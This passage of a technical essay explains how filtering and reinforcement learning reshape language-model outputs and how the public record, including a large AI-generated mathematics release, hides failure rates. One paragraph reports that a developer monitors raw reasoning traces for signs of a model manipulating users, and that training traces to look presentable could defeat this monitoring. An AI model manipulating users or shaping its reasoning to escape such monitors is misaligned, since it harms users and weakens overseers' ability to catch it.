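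Likelihood may be a worse guide for models that already reason at length. Qwen3-4B, which was trained to do so, solved 46.8 per cent of HumanEval with ordinary sampling, 40.8 per cent at a low temperature and 45.7 per cent with Karan and Du's method. Azizi and colleagues suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes the model end its reasoning too soon. Their method, which sharpens gradually, reached 50.6 per cent. Ji and colleagues tried power sampling on a DeepSeek model already trained with reinforcement learning, and gained only 1 to 3 points over ordinary sampling.

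These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and most date from 2024. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32 billion parameters, and the newest are Qwen3 models from 2025. On MATH500, Zhou and colleagues' best method scored 80.2 per cent with Qwen3-8B-Base, only 3 points more than low-temperature sampling. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 2.0 to only 9.4 per cent.

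## Training a model on its accepted outputs

Most of the methods described so far use extra computation for every text they produce. Training can do this work in advance. A developer draws many texts from the base model, keeps those that pass a check, and trains a model to predict their tokens. The trained model then writes one token at a time, without extra drafts, trial continuations or a verifier. If the training were perfect, its outputs would have the same distribution as the base model's outputs conditioned on passing the check.

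### How a model absorbs the selection

During next-token training, the model reads a text up to some prefix s and gives each possible next token v a probability q(v | s). Its penalty is −log q(v | s) for the token that actually comes next. If f(v | s) is the share of training texts with prefix s that continue with v, the average penalty after s is

−Σ f(v | s) · log q(v | s), summed over all tokens v

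This is smallest when q equals f. The training texts are accepted drafts from the base model, so with enough of them f is the effective next-token distribution, and the trained model learns

q(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

In the running example, the trained model learns to begin with A 28 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent. Ideally, it then writes only continuations that pass, so it needs one attempt, while rejection sampling needs four on average.

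The developer never has to calculate h, but it can be found by comparing the two models. The trained model's probability for A divided by the base model's is 0.28/0.7 = 0.4, which is h(A)/h(start). For a whole accepted text, the ratio is 1/h(start), or 4, so a reader with access to both models could work out the acceptance rate, h(start), from one accepted text. After real training, the ratio varies between accepted texts, and the variation indicates how far the model is from exact conditioning.

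STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied this kind of training to reasoning. A model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each problem, and the traces that end in the right answer are used to train the model for the next round. When the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the right answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer. The hinted traces come from a different prompt, so they don't follow the conditioned distribution. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves out the hints. It samples many solutions to each problem and trains on the correct ones.

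Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) alternates between checking and training in much smaller steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model gets a reward of 1 if its finished text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is its pass rate. The simplest algorithm changes the model's parameters in proportion to each draft's reward times the gradient of the draft's log-probability. Rejected drafts have a reward of 0 and don't affect the update, so this amounts to ordinary next-token training on the accepted drafts. The program then draws new drafts from the updated model. Practical algorithms such as GRPO also lower the probability of rejected drafts.

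The reward can include other preferences, such as one for shorter reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each reasoning token. With a factor of 0.999, a correct trace of 200 reasoning tokens earns 0.82 and one of 1,000 earns 0.37. They prove that if the factor is close enough to 1, the model that earns the most reward in a finite set has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate models, the shortest correct traces. On mathematics problems, this training made traces much shorter without lowering accuracy.

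### Rewards with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The training then maximises

average reward − b · KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model's distribution q from the base model's distribution p, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(R(x)/b) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · exp(R(y)/b), summed over all texts y

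and R(x) is the reward for the text x. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why. For any other distribution, the objective is lower by exactly b times that distribution's divergence from this one.

With a pass/fail reward, exp(R/b) is e^(1/b) for an accepted text and 1 for a rejected one. If the base model's pass rate is c, the new pass rate is

c · e^(1/b) / (c · e^(1/b) + 1 − c)

For c = 0.25 and b = 0.5, this is 0.71. The table shows how the running example changes as the penalty becomes weaker.

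| Penalty strength b | Pass rate | Probability of starting with A |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Exact conditioning | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Accepted texts keep their relative probabilities at every value of b above zero, and the distribution approaches exact conditioning as b falls toward zero. At b = 0, the objective has more than one best solution, because a model that always writes the same accepted text gets the same full reward as a model that matches exact conditioning.

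Some developers remove the penalty. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train this way in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* and describe how the more probable correct traces tend to crowd out the others. The model samples them more often, so training reinforces them more often. In a simplified model where each text has its own adjustable score, the simplest algorithm raises an accepted text's score, on average, in proportion to p(x) · (1 − pass rate). If one accepted text is twice as probable as another, its score rises twice as fast, so it becomes more than twice as probable, whereas exact conditioning would have kept the ratio at two.

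### From scores for whole texts to scores for tokens

A reward applies to a whole text, but a language model has to choose tokens. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out the exact translation. Suppose a text's total score is the sum of contributions r(s, v) from each token v after its prefix s, and the goal is to produce texts with probability proportional to the exponential of the total score. Working backwards from the end of the text, define

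Q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V(sv)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, v), summed over all tokens v

with Q equal to r for the token that ends the text. A model that chooses v with probability exp(Q(s, v) − V(s)) then produces whole texts with exactly the intended probabilities. This recursion is known in reinforcement learning as the soft Bellman equation.

If r(s, v) is log p(v | s) and rejected texts get a very large negative score at the end, V(s) approaches log h(s), the log of the survival probability. The recursion then becomes the logarithm of the rule that h at a prefix is the average of h one token later. In the running example, Q is log 0.07 = −2.66 for A and log 0.18 = −1.71 for B, and V is log 0.25 = −1.39. Subtracting V from each Q and taking exponentials gives the same probabilities as before, 0.28 for A and 0.72 for B.

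Blondel and colleagues prove that token scores and text scores correspond one-to-one. Going from token scores to text scores takes time proportional to the length, but the reverse takes exponential time, because V depends on every possible continuation. Training avoids this calculation. They also prove that if a model can represent any function, next-token training on a set of texts gives the same distribution as fitting a score to whole texts. A model trained to predict one token at a time can therefore learn to look ahead.

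The experiments used artificial languages small enough to list every text, the largest with 65,536 texts. A small network that scored whole texts and one that predicted tokens reached the same minimum loss at nearly the same speed.

A real network only approximates the right token scores. If its error is never more than ε and texts have at most T tokens, Blondel and colleagues prove that its divergence from the intended distribution is at most

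2 · T · ε

For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, that bound is 10 nats, which guarantees very little. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound of T · ε²/2, or 0.025 nats here. Both bounds require the error to be small after every prefix, including prefixes that rarely occur in training.

Blondel and colleagues also show that some Transformer, the usual type of network for language models, can make the error as small as desired. Its internal representation of each token has to grow with the vocabulary, and they don't prove that training would find the right parameters. In the earlier factoring example, the token scores would remain hard to compute however much accepted text the model was trained on.

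Sudoku can be used to measure the gap between what a network could represent and what it learns. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so a model that learned next-token prediction perfectly would solve every puzzle. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), models with standard training solved 78.0 per cent of 4×4 puzzles but only 12.5 per cent of 9×9 ones. A model trained to run several internal steps before choosing a token, and to predict the next several tokens from those steps, solved 93.5 per cent of the 4×4 puzzles and 35.5 per cent of the 9×9 ones. Adding blank "pause" tokens, which also give the model more computation, raised the 4×4 figure to 86.0 per cent but left the 9×9 figure at 12.5 per cent.

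### Easy prompts supply most of the survivors

The running example has a single prompt. With many prompts, filtering also changes how often each one appears in the training data. If a program draws the same number of answers to every prompt and keeps all that pass, each prompt's share of the data is proportional to its pass rate. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 90 per cent, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 1 per cent. Out of 100 answers to each prompt, on average 90 pass for an easy prompt and one passes for a hard prompt, so easy prompts supply 98.9 per cent of the training set.

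A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the prompts with the most examples have the most influence, although an ideal learner would still learn the right distribution for each prompt. A quota, such as four accepted answers per prompt, removes this imbalance but requires about 400 drafts for each hard prompt. Hard prompts also have more false passes among their accepted answers, as with best-of-N.

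GRPO weights prompts differently. It draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a value of 2.65. If seven succeed, each gets 0.38. If all eight fail, every value is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest prompts therefore contribute nothing to the reward signal. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, all eight answers fail in 92 per cent of groups.

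Easy prompts can also come to make up most of the training weight as the model improves. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem in each pass. Problems with seven or eight correct answers grew from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent of the training weight. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent, but accuracy on separate test problems levelled off at about 72 per cent.

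### Repeated rounds of selection

A developer can train on accepted texts, draw new texts from the trained model, and filter again. Suppose the check keeps a text x with probability a(x), as when people are more likely to share some outputs than others. After one round of ideal training, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) · a(x), where p₀ is the original model. The next round multiplies by a(x) again. After t rounds,

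p_t(x) = p₀(x) · a(x)ᵗ / Σ p₀(y) · a(y)ᵗ, summed over all texts y

With a fixed pass/fail check, the acceptance probability a(x) is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and ideal rounds after the first have no effect. With graded acceptance, each round sharpens the distribution further. If two texts start out equally common and the check keeps one 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, the first is 3.2 times as common as the second after 10 rounds and 361 times as common after 50. If a(x) is the original model's probability for the text, t rounds give the power distribution with exponent t + 1.

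*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) studies a similar loop in which people choose among several outputs. Image generators such as Midjourney, for example, offer four pictures for a prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. In the paper's setup, a user sees K outputs and picks one, choosing output x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much people like x. The next model trains on the chosen outputs.

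When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(r(x)) and renormalises. After t rounds, the factor is e^(t·r(x)), and the resulting distribution is the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning with b = 1/t. The developer gets this result by ordinary training on the chosen outputs, without measuring r. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest r, in their original proportions to one another.

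One experiment used the CIFAR-10 dataset of small pictures, which has ten classes of object. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When selection favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second test, selection favoured pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

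Repeated training on unfiltered synthetic data can make models much worse, an effect called model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the data through verification can prevent this. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, however, the selection itself causes the loss of variety.

Adding real data to every round limits that loss. When a third of the training data was synthetic, the ten classes stayed in roughly equal proportions and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence from the reference data that depends on the number of candidates per choice, K, and the synthetic share. With K = 2 and a third of the data synthetic, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

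*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the earlier assumption that people's tastes stay fixed and lets preferences drift towards whatever the system produces. In its model, when training uses only chosen outputs, any output with distinct features can take over completely if both it and the preference for it are strong enough at the start, so the final result depends on the starting point as well as on quality. With enough reference data in each round, the system instead settles into the same state from any starting point. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when someone chose the training outputs maliciously.

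### Does the training add abilities or only sharpen?

Conditioning can't produce an output that has zero probability under the base model. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same limit in practice. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If RLVR only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k. If it adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get hundreds of attempts.

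Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The trained models' solutions also had a reasonable probability under the base models. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

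A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's result on these problems.

Several later measurements are consistent with this finding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4 per cent.

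Training that exactly conditioned the model on acceptance would raise the pass rate to 100 per cent on every problem the base model could ever solve, so pass@k could not fall for any k. Real training can lower pass@k because it can raise the pass rate on some problems at the expense of others. For example, if a model starts with a pass rate of 5 per cent on every problem, training might raise the rate to 60 per cent on half of them and lower it to 0.1 per cent on the rest. Pass@1 would then rise from 5 to 30 per cent, while pass@256 would fall from nearly 100 to 61 per cent.

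Chen and colleagues argue that such losses can hide real gains. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chance explains part of this change. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 1 in 500, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, even with no training in between.

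Their other experiment is less affected by this problem because it compares overall pass@256. They trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved had the opposite effect. The failed problems provided no correct answers to reinforce, so training could only lower the probability of the sampled wrong answers, which left more probability for all others. This requires an algorithm that still penalises failures when every attempt in a group fails, which standard GRPO does not do.

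They turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves reliably. It also gives successes less weight than failures. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
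| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

BBG avoids the losses at 256 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy is slightly lower. Its 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only about three problems, because the competition has 30. On two other benchmarks, BBG's pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's.

Other replies are based on changing what happens before or during reinforcement learning. ProRL (2025) argued that longer and more carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when an early model was trained first on worked solutions and then on rewards, but applying reinforcement learning directly to the same model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper attributes this difference to a model having less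 left to discover once it has seen the solutions.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues find problems near the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, train it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then apply GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain comes from both teaching and selection, so it fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can do.

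The evidence from tasks with tools is suggestive. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 200 questions that required searching a set of documents. They then tested it on 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and failed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage over imitation is clearer. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed and failed only one that the imitation model solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting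 strategies the base model already had.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, and presents this as evidence of new abilities. Sharpening could produce the same result. If training raised the pass rate on a problem from 5 to 70 per cent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 91 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for 16 attempts by the base model. Separating the two explanations requires giving both models the same large number of attempts.

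Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Language models normally give every token some probability above zero, so almost no answer is strictly impossible, though a solution with a probability of one in a trillion is very unlikely to turn up in a training run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that training can't extend the set of possible outputs under standard conditions, and that how much this matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

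A network can also improve on problems where it has no accepted answers, because it shares parameters across prompts. The reweighting formula does not account for this transfer. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned separate functions f and g. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), which the earlier training had left out, and the skill carried over to new settings.

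Before training, Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step separately. If complete solutions already appear, reinforcement learning should mostly make them more frequent. If the model can do the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it to combine them, provided some attempts succeed. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

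In Qu's tests of three small models on artificial tasks, some models performed every step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of worked examples showing the steps combined, the models began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

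## What reaches the public record

Comparing a trained model with its base model would show how strongly selection acted, but most readers have access to neither. They have only the released texts, and the failed drafts are usually gone by then, which limits what anyone can infer about the model.

### Where failed drafts go

Most failed drafts never leave the sampler. A program that draws 16 answers and returns one normally deletes the other 15, and a decoder that blocks a token never generates the text that would have followed it. Developers may keep rejected drafts in their logs, but they rarely publish them.

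Companies hide more in their products. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor raw traces for signs that a model was manipulating users. It reasoned that this works only if nobody trains the model to make its traces presentable, and it didn't want to show users traces without that training. Anthropic displayed full traces when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but switched to summaries of long traces with the Claude 4 models in May. Its documentation said this was to prevent misuse. Hiding traces can also protect a company's competitive advantage, because competitors can use published traces as training data.

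Some developers make a model's full reasoning available. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so anyone who runs it can read every token of its reasoning, including abandoned attempts. But a full trace records only one run. If a program ran the model 16 times and returned the best answer, the trace for that answer would omit the other 15 runs.

Authors then choose what to publish. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal model and reported that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. To interpret the $200, a reader would also need to know how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. If it had also failed on 90 similar problems at $200 each, OpenAI would have spent $2,000 per solution.

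Failures are scarce in the public record, but some do appear. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared an internal model's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a set of unpublished research questions written by leading mathematicians. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, put the number solved at five, so readers could also examine the failed attempts. Wrong texts also get published when a check passes them by mistake.

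### OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They address 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

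The success rate depends on what counts as a success. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Full solution or special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
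| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |

About nine problems in ten led to no published result, so Marcus (2026) overstated the case when he complained, the day after the release, that "We know nothing about the failure rate" (*Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). But the nine-in-ten figure is per problem, and the failure rate per attempt could be much higher.

Suppose the model attempted each problem N times and solved a share F of the problems at least once. Its average success rate per attempt is between F/N, if it solved each of those problems only once, and F, if it solved them on every attempt. If F is 9.3 per cent and N is ten, the rate could be anywhere from 0.93 to 9.3 per cent, but if N is unknown, there is no useful lower limit.

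*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt given to a single agent. The statement makes it unlikely that large teams of agents produced most of the results, but it doesn't establish how many attempts the model made. OpenAI could have submitted the same prompt many times, and the statement describes only the runs that produced results.

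The effort also varied between problems. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation. They also count 90 of the results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is 18 per cent of the list, about twice the overall rate. Either the ranking is a poor guide to difficulty, or OpenAI put more effort into famous problems.

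OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. This average includes only successes. If each failed problem used as much, the total would be about 32 hours per problem with a result. Failures may well have used more, since a run can stop when it finds a proof but otherwise continues to its limit.

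The choice of the 4,000 problems also matters. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent. Both figures could be accurate for the same model if the earlier problems were easier or OpenAI allowed more attempts at each. A mathematician cannot tell from either figure how likely the model is to solve some other open problem.

OpenAI must also have held the manuscripts to some standard before releasing them, but its statement gives no rule for those without a formal proof. Xena estimates that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. For about one in eight of the theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Marcus asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean checked it afterwards, or whether the two worked in a loop. In a loop, the model may reach a finished proof only after hundreds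 of rejected steps, even from a single prompt.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. As Retraction Watch explains, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs amount to about 2 per cent of the manuscripts, but this counts only faults found within four days. If specialists had closely read only 100 of the 722, the same 17 faulty manuscripts would imply an error rate nearer 17 per cent.

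Errors in this collection can also spread, because some manuscripts depend on others. One proof concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof uses new results from two other papers in the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86 per cent.

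Lean code makes checking easier, but someone still has to run the check. The Xena post describes an attempt to check a different project, Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For many papers in OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run all the tests the post recommends.

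None of these gaps weakens a properly checked proof, which is valid however many earlier drafts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, describes AI's earlier mathematical discoveries as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Selection doesn't undermine conclusions of that kind, but conclusions about how often the model succeeds, or what its typical output is like, require information about the failures.

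### Many models could have produced the same survivors

A large enough collection of published text would not make up for this missing information. Suppose a reader has so many accepted texts that they know the exact probability q(x) of each one. Now take any candidate base model, with probabilities p′(x), for which some number M satisfies

q(x) ≤ M · p′(x) for every text x

The candidate model can be very different from the real one, provided it gives some probability to every text that appears, and never too little compared with q. Define a filter that accepts each text x with probability

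a(x) = q(x) / (M · p′(x))

The value a(x) is never above 1, so it is a valid acceptance probability. The chance that the candidate model writes x and the filter accepts it is p′(x) · a(x) = q(x)/M. The values of q sum to 1 over all texts, so the overall acceptance rate is 1/M. Dividing q(x)/M by this rate gives q(x), so the accepted texts have exactly the distribution that the reader observed.

The same accepted texts can therefore come from a good model with a light filter or a poor model with a severe one. In the running example, 28 per cent of accepted texts begin with A and 72 per cent with B. The table lists several combinations of base model and filter that produce these proportions.

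| Base probability of A | A texts accepted | B texts accepted | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 39% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 100% | 42% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 100% | 7% |

The fourth row is the true one, and it has the same base model as the third. Even a reader who knew the base probabilities for A and B could therefore use the survivors to work out only the ratio between the two pass rates, which is one to six, and not the acceptance rate.

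The argument allows any filter, including very strange ones, but readers often know enough from outside the texts to rule most of them out. For example, a reader who knows that every published proof passed Lean can conclude that the filter did not accept proofs at random.

### What disclosure would add

The acceptance rate, Z, is the easiest thing to disclose, and it limits what the base model's probabilities can be. Accepted copies of a text x make up a fraction Z · q(x) of everything the base model writes, so the base model's probability p(x) must be at least that large. In the running example, Z is 0.25. Accepted texts that begin with A make up 0.07 of all drafts, and those that begin with B make up 0.18, so the base probability of A is between 0.07 and 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

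That range is wide because three-quarters of the drafts are missing. If 90 per cent had passed, with the same proportions among the survivors, the range would be 0.25 to 0.35. In general, the total variation distance between the base model and the accepted texts is at most 1 − Z. Published text is therefore a good guide to the base model when nearly all drafts pass, but a very poor one when only one in a thousand does.

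A random sample of rejected drafts fills the gap. If r(x) is the probability of x among the rejected texts, then

p(x) = Z · q(x) + (1 − Z) · r(x)

In the example, 84 per cent of the rejected texts begin with A, so the base probability is 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.70. The reader can then also calculate the filter's chance of accepting a text x, which is Z · q(x)/p(x). The rejected texts have to be a random sample, since a developer who released only the most promising ones would add a second layer of selection.

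Disclosing the acceptance rule helps most when every text has some chance of passing. If a filter accepts A texts 10 per cent of the time and B texts 60 per cent, and the accepted texts are 28 per cent A and 72 per cent B, readers who know the rule can divide 0.28 by 0.1 and 0.72 by 0.6 to get 2.8 and 1.2. Rescaling these gives the base model's probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. With a strict pass/fail check, readers can recover only the relative base-model probabilities of the texts that pass.

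Attempt counts are much more informative across many problems than for a single one. If a model first solves a problem on attempt 40, the natural estimate of its success rate is one in 40, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 1,600 to one in 11. The counts for unsolved problems matter too, because without them the average covers only the problems the model solved.

Epoch AI's benchmark comes closer to full disclosure than most announcements. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run. If a verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI records it on the problem's page, but it adds the problem to the headline total only after a mathematician confirms the solution. Because the number of runs is known, a reader can apply the earlier limits. If a model solved 8 per cent of the problems in at least one run, its average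 success rate per run would be between 2 and 8 per cent.

With access to the model, anyone could generate new drafts and count the failures, so most of these disclosures would be unnecessary. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. Its recommendations draw on more than 600 responses from the mathematical community. OpenAI did not follow this request in October, but it published the prompts for ten proofs, with a summary of the model's reasoning for each, and said it was working towards releasing the model. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because a summary can leave out the failed attempts that a reader would need to count.

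### Measuring selection in bits

The strength of a pass/fail filter can be expressed as a number of bits:

bits of selection = −log₂(pass rate)

For exact conditioning, the amount of selection in bits equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, which was two bits in the running example. A check that passes one draft in a million applies about 20 bits of selection. The bits from successive filters add up, provided each pass rate is measured on the texts that passed the previous filters. A check that passes one draft in four, followed by an editor who keeps one in eight of those, applies 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

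By this measure, OpenAI applied 3.4 bits of selection to the problems in its October release if any published result counts as a success, and 4.1 bits if only full solutions count. The amount of selection among drafts of each proof is separate and remains unknown.

The number of bits of selection limits how much more common a feature can become. If a feature occurs in a share f of the base model's texts, and a share Z of those texts is accepted, the feature can occur in at most f/Z of the accepted ones. With two bits of selection, something that appears in 1 per cent of drafts can appear in at most 4 per cent of accepted texts. If letters were random, the first letters of a poem's four lines would spell a particular word once in 26⁴ poems, or about 457,000, so selection would need 18.8 bits to make this certain. A reader who knew that the author had picked the poem from ten drafts could rule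 out selection as a likely explanation. Without the number of drafts, the reader couldn't tell whether the model had planned the word or an editor had picked the poem from a very large number of drafts.

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern applies the idea to a picture of an eye in a jar, made with the image generator Midjourney. Gwern chose one of four pictures in each of five to ten rounds. A choice among four carries at most two bits, so the selection added fewer than 20 bits. The text prompt added up to 20 more, a profile based on more than 9,000 earlier ratings added up to 13, and a style reference added up to 9. With some small edits, the total was at most about 65 bits, which Gwern compares with fewer than 10 for an ordinary blog illustration made from a short prompt.

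These are upper limits, as Gwern stresses, and the real effect of the selection was probably smaller. If the four pictures are independent, the earlier best-of-N formula gives only 0.92 bits per round, so five to ten rounds give about 5 to 9 bits.

Readers also can't tell from the number of bits what the selection was for. Gwern attributes 0.25 bits of waste to rejecting pictures with mangled hands, which corresponds to a defect in about one picture in six. A better image model would make those rejections unnecessary and leave more of the selection for the idea the picture was meant to express. Similarly, ten bits of selection on a proof could make it more likely to be correct or merely make it shorter.

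### People publish finished drafts too

Human writing has passed through similar filters. Novelists throw away chapters, and mathematicians usually publish the argument that worked without the ones that failed. Research journals add their own selection. If many teams test a treatment that has no effect, and journals publish only results that meet the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, every published result is a false positive. That threshold applies 4.3 bits of selection. Readers can't tell from a finished article how many studies or drafts came before it.

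Since language models learn from this record, the missing drafts could affect what they learn. Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the solutions in training text mostly omit the exploration that produced them, so a model that learns to imitate those solutions doesn't learn how to find them. They use the term "Meta Chain-of-Thought" for the reasoning that goes into finding a chain of thought.

This describes textbooks and research papers well. A published proof may open with a surprising construction that took its author months to find. That first step has a high probability among finished proofs because its survival probability is high, which the author learned by trying other steps that failed. A model trained on finished proofs has to predict that step without first trying others.

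However, a model with unlimited examples and computation could learn the distribution of finished solutions without ever seeing a failed draft, just as a model trained on accepted outputs learns the filter's effect. The difficulty is that a model can do only limited computation before each token, as with the earlier text that put a number before its prime factors. Writing out the search gives the model more steps for that computation. The argument by Xiang and colleagues is therefore most convincing for problems where a solution is much harder to find than to check.

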